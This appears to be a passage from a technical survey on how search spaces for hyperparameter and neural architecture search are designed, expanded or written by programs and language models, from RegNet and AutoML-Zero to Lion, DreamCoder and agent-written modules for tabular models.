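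With three settings, α must therefore be at least −1 and below −2/3. The exponent is 0.65 at α = −0.9 and 1.25 at α = −0.5, where the bound no longer shows that the search converges. At α = −1 the exponent is 1/2 for any number of settings, so quadrupling the number of trials roughly halves the bound on average regret. Doubling the volume at regular intervals expands the search space much faster. With three settings and a doubling every nine trials, the volume after 300 trials is about 8.6 billion times the original, compared with 386 times under HuBO with α = −1.

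Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes a finite optimum, a score drawn from a Gaussian process, and a limit on how often steep changes occur. The bound also applies only once the box has reached the optimum, which may take very long. If the optimum lies ten original box widths from the centre and the centre stays fixed, the box would need about 100 million trials to reach it with α = −1.

HuBO therefore also moves the centre of the box towards the best setting found so far, within a fixed region that people choose. In the experiments, this region was twice as wide as the test domain, so they probably tested moving the box as much as letting it grow without limit. HuBO did better than the method of Ha and colleagues and four others on standard test functions with few settings. On a function with five settings, α = −1 worked better than −0.95 or −0.9, in line with the theory.

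When there are many settings, even finding the highest UCB in a growing box becomes difficult. A variant of HuBO searches only small cubes placed at random in the box, and adds another cube with each trial. It found a good controller for a simulated lunar lander with 12 parameters.

### Newer ways to set a range

Some newer searches work in a small region that moves as they progress. *Example-driven Parametrisations for Bayesian Shape Optimisation* tests a version of one such method, TuRBO, that lets the region leave the original box. Over 50 runs of 300 trials each, the size of that box had little effect on the search's progress. In *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the region also moves and changes size, but it stays inside an initial box that the researchers assume contains the optimum.

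Zhao and colleagues calculate the range before the search. The best learning rate depends on unknown quantities such as d₀, the distance between the starting model and the best one. In a simple case without noise, T well-tuned steps guarantee an excess error of at most about L · d₀²/T², where L measures how sharply the error surface curves. The starting model's excess error is at most G · d₀, where G is the slope at that point, which the program can measure. If d₀ were larger than G · T²/L, training would have a worse guarantee than the untrained starting point, so the search can ignore such distances.

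The user only has to enter small positive values for the unknown L and the smallest distance to consider, and these need not be correct. With G = 10, T = 1,000 and 0.001 for both values, the distances range from 0.001 to 10^10, which a doubling grid covers with about 45 values. This example applies to convex problems, whose error surface has no misleading local minima. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem. A second version of the method covers non-convex problems with a smooth error surface, and its guaranteed rate is close to the best possible.

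All of these methods still need someone to supply the list of settings. HuBO can reach any combination of real values for the listed hyperparameters, but it will never vary a hyperparameter that is not on the list.

The choice of which settings to tune can matter a great deal. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, tuned six kinds of hyperparameter for a small language model, first with one value of each for the whole model and then with separate values for 13 types of component. With the best shared values, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the performance it reached with separate values. The researchers chose this split themselves, but language models can now also choose which settings to tune. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), a language model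 specifies the settings and their ranges, and a conventional optimizer tunes them.

### Scoring a whole space of architectures

A numerical range is easy to extend because numbers continue past both ends. Architectures usually have no natural order, so redesigning a set of them requires a way to tell whether one set is better than another.

Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* that comparing search spaces by the best network found in each can mislead. They repeatedly compared a sample of 100 networks with a sample of 1,000 from the same space, and the larger sample contained the better network in 90% of cases. A team that tries more networks can therefore appear to have a better space.

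They proposed comparing the full distribution of errors instead. If n sampled networks have errors e_1 to e_n, then

F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / n

One space looks better than another if its F is higher at every error level, meaning that a larger share of its networks has an error below that level. The comparison must also allow for network size. When the team controlled for the number of parameters or the amount of computation, most of the large apparent gap between two of the spaces in the study disappeared.

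The team trained over 100,000 networks to check the method, but found that 100 to 1,000 per space are enough to use it.

### RegNet: people narrow the space

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) used these distributions to simplify a large space step by step. The networks in this space have four stages, each a row of identical blocks. Each stage has four settings: the number of blocks, their width, and two details of their internal structure, the bottleneck ratio and the group width. At each step, the researchers sampled 500 networks of similar computational cost, trained them for only ten epochs and looked for patterns among the good ones. They then tested a restriction based on those patterns.

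| Restriction added | Free settings | Candidates | Effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.8 × 10^18 | Starting point |
| Same bottleneck ratio in all stages | 13 | 6.8 × 10^16 | Almost none |
| Same group width in all stages | 10 | 3.2 × 10^14 | Almost none |
| Width never decreases | 10 | 1.3 × 10^13 | Substantially better |
| Number of blocks never decreases | 10 | 5.5 × 10^11 | Better |
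| Widths follow a stepped line (RegNet) | 6 | 3 × 10^8 | Better on average; best networks kept |

The last restriction came from a plot of the 20 best networks, whose widths rose roughly in a straight line from block to block. For block j, counting from zero, RegNet first computes a width on such a line:

u_j = w_0 + w_a · j

It then rounds u_j to the nearest step in the series w_0, w_0 · w_m, w_0 · w_m², and so on, measuring distance on a logarithmic scale. With w_0 = w_a = 24, w_m = 2 and 11 blocks, the line gives widths of 24, 48, 72 and so on up to 264. After rounding, the network has one block of width 24, one of 48, three of 96 and six of 192. The width and length of all four stages thus depend on only four numbers (w_0, w_a, w_m and the number of blocks), where previously they took eight.

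Good networks are common in the resulting space, so the final search could be simple. For each level of computation, the team tried 25 random settings and kept the best. Under the same training conditions, a large RegNet had an error of 20.1% on ImageNet, compared with 21.5% for EfficientNet-B5. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search, and the B5 version needs slightly more computation than the RegNet. At the smallest size, EfficientNet was better, with an error of 24.9% against RegNet's 25.9%. EfficientNet's published errors are much lower because its creators trained it for longer and used extra techniques.

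People made every decision, using the distributions as evidence, and the paper describes the method as "human-in-the-loop". They left out two further restrictions that improved the distribution because they wanted to keep the networks varied. Every step except the last only removed candidates from the previous space. The last step changed how the program describes a network.

### AutoSpace: a program selects the building blocks

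*AutoSpace* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2021) automated more of the work by selecting a short list of cells for each layer of a network. An ordinary architecture search then chooses among them. A cell has six connections, each with one of five operations: two kinds of ordinary convolution, a depthwise convolution, the identity, or zero, which removes the connection. With three choices of internal width and two ways to combine results, there are 5^6 × 3 × 2 = 93,750 possible cells. Each layer of a 21-layer network can use any of these cells, so there are about 10^104 possible networks.

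The selection repeats these steps:

1. For each layer, draw nine cells from a population, favouring those with high fitness scores.
2. Place them side by side in a supernet and add up their outputs, weighted by the scores.
3. Train the supernet on ImageNet. Training adjusts the scores as well as the network's weights, so cells that help reduce the error gain influence.
4. Create mutated copies of the best cells and add them to the population.

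At the end, the nine highest-scoring cells in each layer form the new search space. The program scores only individual cells, not the space as a whole. Zhou and colleagues rejected error distributions because each comparison would take 25,000 GPU-hours. That figure is based on training 50,000 networks, far more than the 100 to 1,000 that the 2019 study recommends.

The new space gave better results than a hand-designed one. With the same reinforcement-learning search, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 75.8%, and the resulting network needed 12% less computation. With a random-sampling method, it raised accuracy by about half a point. An evolutionary search through all possible cells, without the selection stage, reached only 73.7%. This is consistent with the difficulty other methods had with the 27 operations in Neural Search-space Evolution, though the search strategy also differed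 here.

People still supplied expert knowledge through a *reference cell*, a design already known to work well. During the first half of the run, the program rejected any mutation that differed too much from it, which cut the computing time for the selection from 5,000 GPU-hours to 960. People also intervened after the search to get the paper's best result, 77.8%. They took the cell that the search had selected most often, used it in every layer and added a module that reweights channels.

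### Moving the ranges of a vision transformer

A program can also move a space of architectures in a chosen direction if the space's options are numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, in *Searching the Search Space of Vision Transformer* (2021). Their networks have four stages, and the program adjusts six kinds of option, including the number of blocks, their width, and the size of the window within which patches can interact. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, the researchers started all four stages with the same choices, such as two, three or four blocks.

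The *E-T error* of a search space is the average of two numbers. One is the mean error of randomly sampled networks that stay within a computing limit, which measures the general quality of the space. The other is the mean error of the 50 best networks in the space, which indicates what a good search could find there. All these errors are measured using weights that the networks share through a supernet. In a check on ten networks, the shared weights performed about as well as retrained ones.

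The program computes the E-T error for each value of an option and fits a straight line through the results. If the line has slope w, every value v changes to

v − ⌊w/τ⌋ · γ

The brackets mean rounding down, γ is the step size for that option, and the threshold τ is 0.4. Suppose networks with two, three and four blocks in some stage have E-T errors of 22.0%, 21.6% and 21.2%. The slope is −0.4, so w/τ is −1. With a step of one block, the new options are three, four and five. As written, the rule is biased towards growth, because any negative slope moves the values up by at least one step, while only a positive slope of at least 0.4 moves them down.

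RegNet and AutoSpace both select from a larger set that people defined beforehand, whereas this program can reach values outside its starting ranges. The number of blocks in the third stage rose at every update, while the number of blocks and the window size in the first stage both fell.

Among networks of about the same size, the best from the initial search space reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% after one update to the space and 82.1% after two. Most of that improvement made up for a deliberately naive starting point. Swin-T, a hand-designed transformer of similar size, reached 81.3%, so the gain over Swin-T was 0.8 points.

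The program could not add a seventh kind of option or a fifth stage. Chen and colleagues also set the step sizes, the threshold and the number of rounds.

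## What happens when the search space is a programming language?

People can also define a search space by supplying a language for expressing candidates, such as a grammar for neural networks, a set of mathematical instructions, or Python. A few rules then cover more candidates than anyone could list, including designs nobody had in mind, but people still choose the primitives and the ways to combine them.

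### Networks from a few rewriting rules

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing placeholders. Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars*, give an example with one placeholder, S, and five possible replacements:

S → Sequential(S, S, S) | Residual(S, S, S) | conv | id | linear

Sequential applies three parts in a row. Residual applies two parts in a row and uses the third as a shortcut around them. The other options are a convolution, the identity and a linear layer, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. To write a network, the program starts with S and makes replacements until no S is left:

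1. S
2. Sequential(S, S, S)
3. Sequential(Residual(S, S, S), Residual(S, S, S), linear)
4. Sequential(Residual(conv, id, conv), Residual(conv, id, conv), linear)

The last line is a complete network, with two residual blocks followed by a linear layer.

Without nesting, the grammar produces three networks: conv, id and linear. With up to one level of nesting, it produces 3 + 2 × 3³ = 57. With up to two levels, as in the example, it produces 3 + 2 × 57³ = 370,389, and with up to three, about 10^17. Some of these descriptions are equivalent, because the position of an identity in a sequence makes no difference. But the rule can be applied without limit, so the reachable space is infinite.

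Grammars also make mutation simple. The program can replace any part that grew from an S with a new one grown from S, and the result always belongs to the space. Requirements that depend on choices in several places, such as that a network's input must reach its output, are harder to express because a context-free rule expands one placeholder at a time. Schrodi and colleagues' program therefore looks one step ahead and avoids choices that would break such a requirement.

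The experiments used a larger grammar that extends a benchmark of about 15,000 architectures to about 10^446. The search used a form of Bayesian optimization that compares networks at several levels of nesting. This method did better than common search methods on six of eight datasets and about equally well on the other two.

Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, started from more basic primitives. Their grammar has no convolution, but a network can assemble one from three steps. The first cuts the image into patches, the second applies a linear layer to each patch, and the third puts the results back together as an image. The main rule of the grammar describes a module, M:

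M → M M | B M A | P M R | C

The first option puts two modules in a row. The second splits the signal into branches (B), processes them and merges the results (A). The third rearranges the data (P), processes it and rearranges it again (R). The last is a single operation (C), such as a linear layer or a normalization. The rest of the grammar consists of a starting rule and five short lists of operations. The full grammar can produce convolutional networks, transformers and many mixtures of the two.

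A program that picks options at random might never finish a network, because most options leave new modules to fill in. M M leaves two and P M R leaves one. B M A leaves two if the signal splits into two branches, but only one if it splits into four or eight, because those branches must share a design. If the three kinds of split are equally likely, that averages 4/3. Let p be the probability of choosing C, and let the other three options share the rest equally. Each M then leaves, on average,

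(1 − p)/3 × (2 + 4/3 + 1) = (1 − p) × 13/9

new modules. This number is below one if p is greater than 4/13, or about 0.31. Ericsson and colleagues set p to 0.32.

They tested the space on eight classification datasets, which include images, text and chess positions:

| Search | Average accuracy, all eight datasets | Average without CIFARTile |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network) | 72.6% | 76.2% |
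| Random search in the DARTS space | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| Random search in einspace | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Evolution in einspace, starting from ResNet-18 | 78.2% | 80.7% |

Random search does much worse in einspace than in the DARTS space because good networks are much rarer there. Evolution starting from ResNet-18 found a better network on every dataset, while evolution starting from random networks did worse on average. The remaining gap to DARTS comes from CIFARTile, a harder variant of CIFAR-10. Ericsson and colleagues think the DARTS space does so well on CIFARTile because its restriction to convolutional networks suits ordinary image tasks.

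### Does a grammar only move the manual work?

Jeong and colleagues object that grammars shift manual effort from designing architectures to designing grammars. Einspace's rules, for example, can't repeat a computation over a sequence, so the search can't find a recurrent network until someone adds a rule for it. People also decided that four or eight branches must share a design, and the best results depended on a network people had already designed.

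But writing a grammar is different work from designing a network. Ericsson and colleagues didn't have to foresee the individual networks their grammar could produce, and they used the same rules for photographs, text and chess. Researchers usually have to rebuild a conventional search space for each new kind of task.

### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from school mathematics

The language can start with very little built in. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used 65 operations that students typically meet by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication and drawing random numbers. The list contains no neural network layers or derivatives, so the search has to find any method of learning from errors.

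A candidate is a program that works on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. One instruction might multiply a matrix by a vector and store the result. The program has three functions:

- **Setup** runs once and can fill the memory with starting values.
- **Predict** receives an example, such as an image, and writes its prediction to a fixed place in memory.
- **Learn** receives the correct answer and can change the memory.

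The evaluator runs Setup, then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs only Predict on new examples and measures the error.

In the main experiments, evolution starts with all three functions empty. It copies one of the better programs, then adds or removes an instruction, changes what an instruction reads or writes, or fills a whole function with random instructions. The test problems are so small that one processor core can process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. Part of this speed comes from skipping programs that make the same first predictions as an earlier one.

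Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues first searched for programs that fit a linear relationship between several inputs and one output. Even though they fixed the number of instructions and allowed only the operations needed, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

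In a more difficult test, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with *backpropagation*, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to the error. The correct answers came from hidden networks with random weights. When the search used only one such network, the evolved program contained that network's weights. When it used up to 100, no single set of weights fit them all, and the search evolved a working Learn function that computes the error, passes it back through the second layer to the first, and adjusts the weights in both.

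The search that produced this result was restricted. Real and colleagues had again fixed the number of instructions, and they allowed all the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained this way, but no others. Learn, for example, could use eight operations. The search still had to find the right arrangement of these operations.

They then removed most of these restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use any of 58 operations and vary in length up to a limit. The task was to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better than a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for logistic regression.

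The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, kept its learning steps to a standard size and predicted with the sum of all its earlier weights. Researchers had already invented similar techniques, and the program was far less accurate than ordinary image classifiers. The hierarchical search by Liu, Simonyan and colleagues, which had convolutions among its primitives, reached about 96% on all ten classes at once. A language with fewer human ideas built in allows more kinds of discovery, but the search must use a lot of computation to rediscover what people already know.

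Real and colleagues also checked whether evolution adapts its programs to the problem. They started from the two-layer network and allowed only ten passes through the training data. In all 30 runs, evolution added a learning rate that shrinks during training, a common technique when time is short. With 100 passes, it did so in only three of 30 runs.

### Lion: a discovered program that people use

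In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for one part of a learning algorithm, the optimizer. Each candidate program receives the weights and their *gradients*, which indicate how changing each weight would affect the error, and returns the change to make to each weight. A program can use any of 45 mathematical functions and have any number of statements.

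Chen and colleagues started the search from AdamW, the most common optimizer. The best of 2 million random programs they also tried was much worse than AdamW. The search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU, Google's specialized AI chip. Each candidate program trained a small model for up to 20 minutes, but the tasks it was intended for could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks about 10 and then 100 times the original size, and discarded those that no longer beat the baseline.

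The chosen program still contained unnecessary steps. Software removed the statements that had no effect, and the researchers simplified the rest. They deleted an arcsine because the results were just as good without it. Three other statements squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since m/√(m²) is 1 for positive m and −1 for negative m, they replaced all three with a single function, sign. The final optimizer, *Lion*, makes these updates at every step:

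w ← w − η · (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients and η the learning rate, while λ pulls the weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. AdamW stores two running averages for each weight and Lion stores only one, so Lion needs less memory.

Chen and colleagues report that Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads. Wolfe writes in *Democratizing AI* that MosaicML also used it to train its MPT-7B language model.

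Lion's advantage in speed has not held up as well. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, questions whether rules found on small tasks carry over to large language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each of 11 optimizers separately on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. When well tuned, Lion and the others that treat each weight individually were about as fast as AdamW. Optimizers that process whole matrices of weights, such as Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Researchers still build on Lion. *LionMuon* (2026) describes a method that alternates Lion steps with occasional Muon steps, which take more compute. It reached a lower error than either optimizer alone on two small language models.

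Chen and colleagues' search used only 45 functions, but it still made no progress until they added a filter for invalid programs. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), free-form code allows new mechanisms but often fails to run, while a narrow set of adjustable formulas is reliable but yields only variations on known methods. The project's compromise is a language for optimizers that checks whether the parts of a program fit together.

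### Naming a useful fragment

In AutoML-Zero, a search for a deeper network has to discover every layer separately, even if the layers are identical. *Library learning* addresses this kind of problem by naming program fragments that prove useful, so the search can use each one as a single primitive. Hierarchical motifs also work as single operations, but a library can keep growing and carry over from one task to the next.

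Suppose a language has four operations, A, B, C and D, and the best program is ABDABD, which is one of 4^6 = 4,096 sequences of length six. The search then adds a fifth symbol, E, that stands for ABD. The best program becomes EE, which is one of only 5² = 25 sequences of length two. E is shorthand for ABD, so the language expresses the same programs as before, but this one is far easier to find.

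Other programs become harder to find. The table shows how many strings a search may have to try if it starts with the shortest and works upwards:

| Program | With four symbols | Written with E | With five symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABDABD | up to 5,460 | EE | up to 30 |
| ABDCCA | up to 5,460 | ECCA | up to 780 |
| DCBADC | up to 5,460 | DCBADC | up to 19,530 |

The last program doesn't contain the fragment, so the extra symbol only adds strings to try. Naming a fragment therefore helps only if it is likely to be useful again. Naming can also enlarge the reachable space if the rules limit program length. With a limit of six symbols, programs in the original language can have at most six operations, while EEEEEE stands for 18.

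In *Recursive Formation and First-Class Reuse of Compositional Capabilities*, Lin (2026) measured the benefit of reuse in a small experiment with operations on number sequences. The search needed 144 attempts to solve a set of tasks when it could use stored combinations as single operations, compared with 16,570 when it had to rebuild them from their parts. The tasks were built to need increasingly deep combinations, so the result is a best case for the method.

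### DreamCoder: a library built from solved problems

The simplest way to build a library is to add every solution to the list of primitives, as in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026). But each addition creates another option to consider at every step, so keeping every solution can slow the search.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a more selective system. It works through a collection of programming problems in three repeating phases:

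1. In the *wake* phase, it searches for programs that solve the problems, guided by a neural network that predicts which functions are likely to help.
2. In the *abstraction* phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library.
3. In the *dreaming* phase, it trains the neural network on solved problems and on random programs written with the new library.

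DreamCoder decides what to add by trying to minimize the total length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it. In the example with four operations, suppose that ABD occurs once in each of three solutions. These three occurrences take up nine symbols. If the library defines E as ABD, the definition takes three symbols and the three uses take one each, so the total falls to six. If ABD occurred only once, naming it would raise the total from three symbols to four.

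The shared fragment may not be visible at first, because programs can do the same thing in different ways. DreamCoder therefore also considers rewritten versions of its solutions. In one case there were about 10^14 versions, which the system compared using a compact representation instead of listing them all. It found *map*, a standard function that applies an operation to every item in a list.

On a set of 109 problems about lists of numbers, DreamCoder's library grew to about 20 functions. One finds the nth largest number in a list, using simpler functions that DreamCoder had learned earlier. With this library, a program that sorts a list needs five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The original language could already express the same program, but in 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find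 it.

The difficulty of a search is roughly b^d, where b is the number of likely options at each step and d is the length of the program. A library reduces d but increases b. The neural network then reduces b by concentrating the search on the most promising options.

According to *VeriBase* (2026), a later system, Stitch, finds shared fragments more efficiently, and LILO adds a language model that helps write the programs. Other projects apply the same idea to mathematics by building libraries of proven lemmas to use in later proofs.

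### A library that grows during one search

DreamCoder learns from many related problems. In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) tried building a library within a single search. Their system evolves Python programs that create levels for four simple video games. A language model writes the changes to the programs, and each program's score combines the validity, quality and variety of its levels.

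Starting at the eighth generation, the language model analyzes the highest-scoring programs every five generations and extracts functions that other programs could reuse. Each function must run without errors before it enters the library. The system also tries to rewrite the original program to call the new functions, and keeps the rewrite only if it behaves like the original.

Siper and colleagues ran 160 searches of 50 generations, half of them with the growing library. They tested each game with and without extra helper functions written by people. The growing library raised the average final score in all eight comparisons. If the library had no effect, the chance that all eight differences would be in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.8%. Three of the four comparisons that included the human-written helpers were not statistically significant on their own.

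In most generations after the early ones, over 80% of new programs called functions that the search had added to its library. Many searches independently produced the same functions, such as one that checks that a position lies within the level or one that ensures there is exactly one player. Searches with the library also made extra calls to the language model to extract functions and rewrite programs. The experiment didn't test these steps separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the library.

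Function definitions don't help every search. In early experiments on optimizers, Chen and colleagues let programs define their own functions, but they saw no improvement and dropped the feature. Good optimizers may be too short to contain much repetition; Lion, for example, takes only a few lines.

Python could already express every function that Siper and colleagues' system added to its library, so one could also describe the whole run as a search of a larger, fixed space. The library still influenced what the search produced. In one game, it gained a function that places an enemy next to a piece of gold, and later programs also placed enemies next to gold.

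## Can a language model write the space for a conventional search?

A language model can write a new network directly in Python, without a grammar or a list of primitives. Regularized evolution and TPE can't search all Python programs, because they need a defined set of options to choose from. In several designs from 2026, a language model therefore writes a limited set of options as code, and an older algorithm looks for the best combination.

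LLaMEA-HPO is a precedent for this idea. According to *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026), a language model wrote whole optimization algorithms in that system, and a conventional tuner, SMAC, set each one's parameters. In the newer designs, the model writes several alternatives for each part of a machine-learning system, so the conventional algorithm also chooses among them.

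Jeong and colleagues argue that language models and conventional architecture search have different strengths. A language model can draw on many published designs, but each of its proposals is close to an independent guess, and it doesn't systematically test how several choices interact. A conventional search tests those interactions systematically, but it needs someone to give it a bounded space.

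### A network with replaceable parts

Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

1. A language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training settings. The program trains them for 30% of the planned epochs, and for no more than an hour each. The model reads the results and proposes more, up to a total of 160. The program then trains the best eight in full and keeps the one with the best validation score, the *seed*.
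2. The model turns the seed into a scaffold with *slots*, and writes several interchangeable modules for each slot. The program keeps at most 20 slots and eight alternatives per slot. Every alternative has to pass a check, and the model gets up to ten attempts to repair one that fails.
3. Regularized evolution tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives, starting from the seed, some variants of it and a few random combinations. The program again trains the best eight in full.

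Most slots hold a large unit, such as a whole stage of the network. Smaller slots between the stages start as the identity, so evolution can insert an extra operation there. Another setting multiplies the seed's learning rate by a factor between 0.25 and 4, because a network may need a different rate once its modules have changed.

With 20 slots and eight alternatives in each, there are 8^20 networks, or about 1.2 × 10^18, not counting the learning rate. Evolution tries 160 of them, about one in 7 × 10^15. The smallest space the prompt allows, with ten slots and four alternatives in each, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 networks, and 160 trials cover 0.015% of them.

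Such a small sample can be enough if good combinations are common. They may well be common here, since random search did about as well as evolution in these spaces, with each ahead on three of six tasks.

### How much the search adds

AgentNAS outperformed every published method in the comparison on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from satellite data and sound recordings to chess positions. The seeds alone had already done so on ten, so evolution added one win, on classifying heart recordings.

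The largest improvement was on Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere and rotated, where evolution lowered the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. That was a single run, and a lucky one. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six of the tasks, with these average errors:

| Task | Seed | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| CIFARTile (photographs in a grid) | 10.3% | 9.1% |
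| Chesseract (outcomes of chess games) | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Language (the language of a written word) | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.57% | 0.66% |

Only the first three improvements were statistically significant. The second column always shows a network other than the seed, even when the seed was better, so a user could avoid some of the losses by keeping the seed. On NinaPro and Language, however, evolution improved the typical validation score, but this didn't carry over to the test data. In the single runs on all 17 tasks, evolution also produced no gain on DeepSea, a genetics task.

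The model-written spaces were useful even when people had designed the seed. Searches starting from ResNet-18 reached 22.0% error on CIFARTile after 160 trials in the slots, compared with 39.4% after 500 trials in einspace, the grammar-based space. The slots were also clearly better on Spherical, where both searches started from another standard network. Einspace was slightly better on the other three tasks that allowed a comparison.

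Jeong and colleagues also report that 160 random networks from their slotted space reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile, while 1,000 from einspace reached 69.1%. This comparison favors the slotted space because its slots surround a seed that took many trials to find. The training settings also differed. When the team retrained AgentNAS's final network for CIFARTile with the settings used for einspace, its error rose from 8.5% to 18.0%, still about half that of the best einspace network.

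The 17 main runs cost $988, including $220 for the language model. Writing the slots and their alternatives cost only about $2 per task.

### Can the model write usable options?

Weaker models were better at writing one good network than a good set of alternatives. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, produced a better seed network than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the study, on both Spherical and CIFARTile. But some of the alternatives it wrote were defective. The network chosen after evolution had an error of 52.9% on Language, compared with 2.4% for the seed, and 23.3% on CIFARTile, compared with 11.1%. Spaces built around one of Claude Haiku 4.5's seeds for Darcy Flow repeatedly failed the program's checks. All of these models are well behind the best ones now available.

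*BBOWP-Bench* (Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can set up a conventional search from a description in words. The model had to name the variables, give their ranges and pick one of ten search algorithms, which then ran for 100 trials. The 23 tasks included hyperparameter tuning, chemistry, car parts and simulated robots. Each result's score was the share of 2,000 randomly composed searches that did no better.

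When the description listed the variables, the four models scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and human experts scored 0.93. With only partial hints or none, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.49. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because the benchmark matches variables by name and gives the worst possible score to any value outside its limits. In one task, the limits for wall thickness were 0.7 and 3.0. GPT-5 mini gave a range of 0.0005 to 0.02, which might be sensible in another unit, but every trial failed because the values were outside the limits.

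The models did better at hyperparameter tuning, where textbooks and published code use the same names for the settings. For a support vector machine, a standard classifier, all four chose the three most important settings and suitable ranges without any hints.

### New modules for tabular data

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) gave people a larger part in the design. It started from five established types of model for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. MLP is a plain neural network, and TabM and RealMLP are more elaborate ones. LightGBM combines many decision trees, and TabICLv2 is a pretrained model that reads the training rows as part of its input.

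People first divided each neural network into modules for data preparation, feature representation, architecture, training and prediction. For LightGBM and TabICLv2, they allowed changes only to data preparation and prediction. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote alternatives for each module. It could read the model's code and the abstract of the original paper, and test its modules on artificial data, but it had no access to the datasets the team would use to compare the results.

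The instructions allowed up to 64 ideas for each type of task. Each idea needed a plausible mechanism and support in the literature, and couldn't repeat something the model already did. The agent had to discard modules that made a run more than ten times slower. It took 30 to about 100 minutes per model type and cost roughly $10.

For MLP on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, the agent added 61 options. They include 12 architectures, 11 ways to represent numerical features and 11 training procedures. Counting the original choice in each of the ten categories as well, there are

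8 × 4 × 5 × 12 × 9 × 13 × 12 × 2 × 3 × 3 ≈ 48.5 million

combinations, before any numerical settings. TPE then chose the modules and the numerical settings together, with 200 trials on most datasets and 100 on the largest.

Across 45 datasets, the larger spaces improved results by a relative 0.6% on average, which would raise an accuracy of 80.0% to about 80.5%. Results on small and medium-sized regression datasets improved by 2.0% on average. On large regression datasets, results for the neural networks and LightGBM barely changed or got slightly worse.

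RealMLP was the exception among the five. Its default settings had already been chosen using results from many datasets. The new modules left it almost unchanged on regression and made it 0.8% worse on medium and large classification datasets. TabICLv2's 0.5% gain may come partly from tuning, because the new version was tuned for 100 trials and the original was not tuned.

The results didn't depend on one lucky set of modules. The team had two agents each write the MLP options five more times, and all ten new spaces did better overall than the original. The winning combination was also different for each of the 18 regression datasets the team examined, so no single new module explains the gains.

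To see whether the number of options mattered, Sergazinov and colleagues removed some of the agent's options at random and repeated the search on 18 datasets. Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, with the original space set at 1000:

| Options added by the agent | Elo rating | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 0% |
| 8 | 1015 | 0.36% |
| 16 | 1026 | 0.49% |
| 32 | 1051 | 0.57% |
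| 48 | 1086 | 0.73% |
| All (61 for regression, 57 for classification) | 1143 | 1.15% |

The smaller steps are uncertain because the results varied a good deal depending on which options the team removed, but the full set is clearly better than the original space. On the usual Elo scale, a 143-point lead means winning about 70% of comparisons.

### The same task without a conventional search

The team also tried an autoresearch loop, in which the agent edits the MLP's training code directly. On four datasets, with 50 trials each, the loop did 0.1% worse on average than TPE in the original space, while TPE in the agent-written space did 1.3% better.

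The comparison is small, with only one run of the loop per dataset. The loop did slightly better than ordinary tuning on one dataset, house, and worse on three. House also accounts for most of the 1.3%, because the agent-written options lowered the error there by 3.3%. The difference in cost is clearer, since the loop cost $20 to $50 per dataset, while the team could reuse one $10 set of modules on all of them.

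Sergazinov and colleagues blame the loop's result partly on how it searches. It tests one edit at a time and has no statistical model of how the score depends on the settings. This especially limits its tuning of numerical settings such as the learning rate, which accounted for much of the possible improvement.

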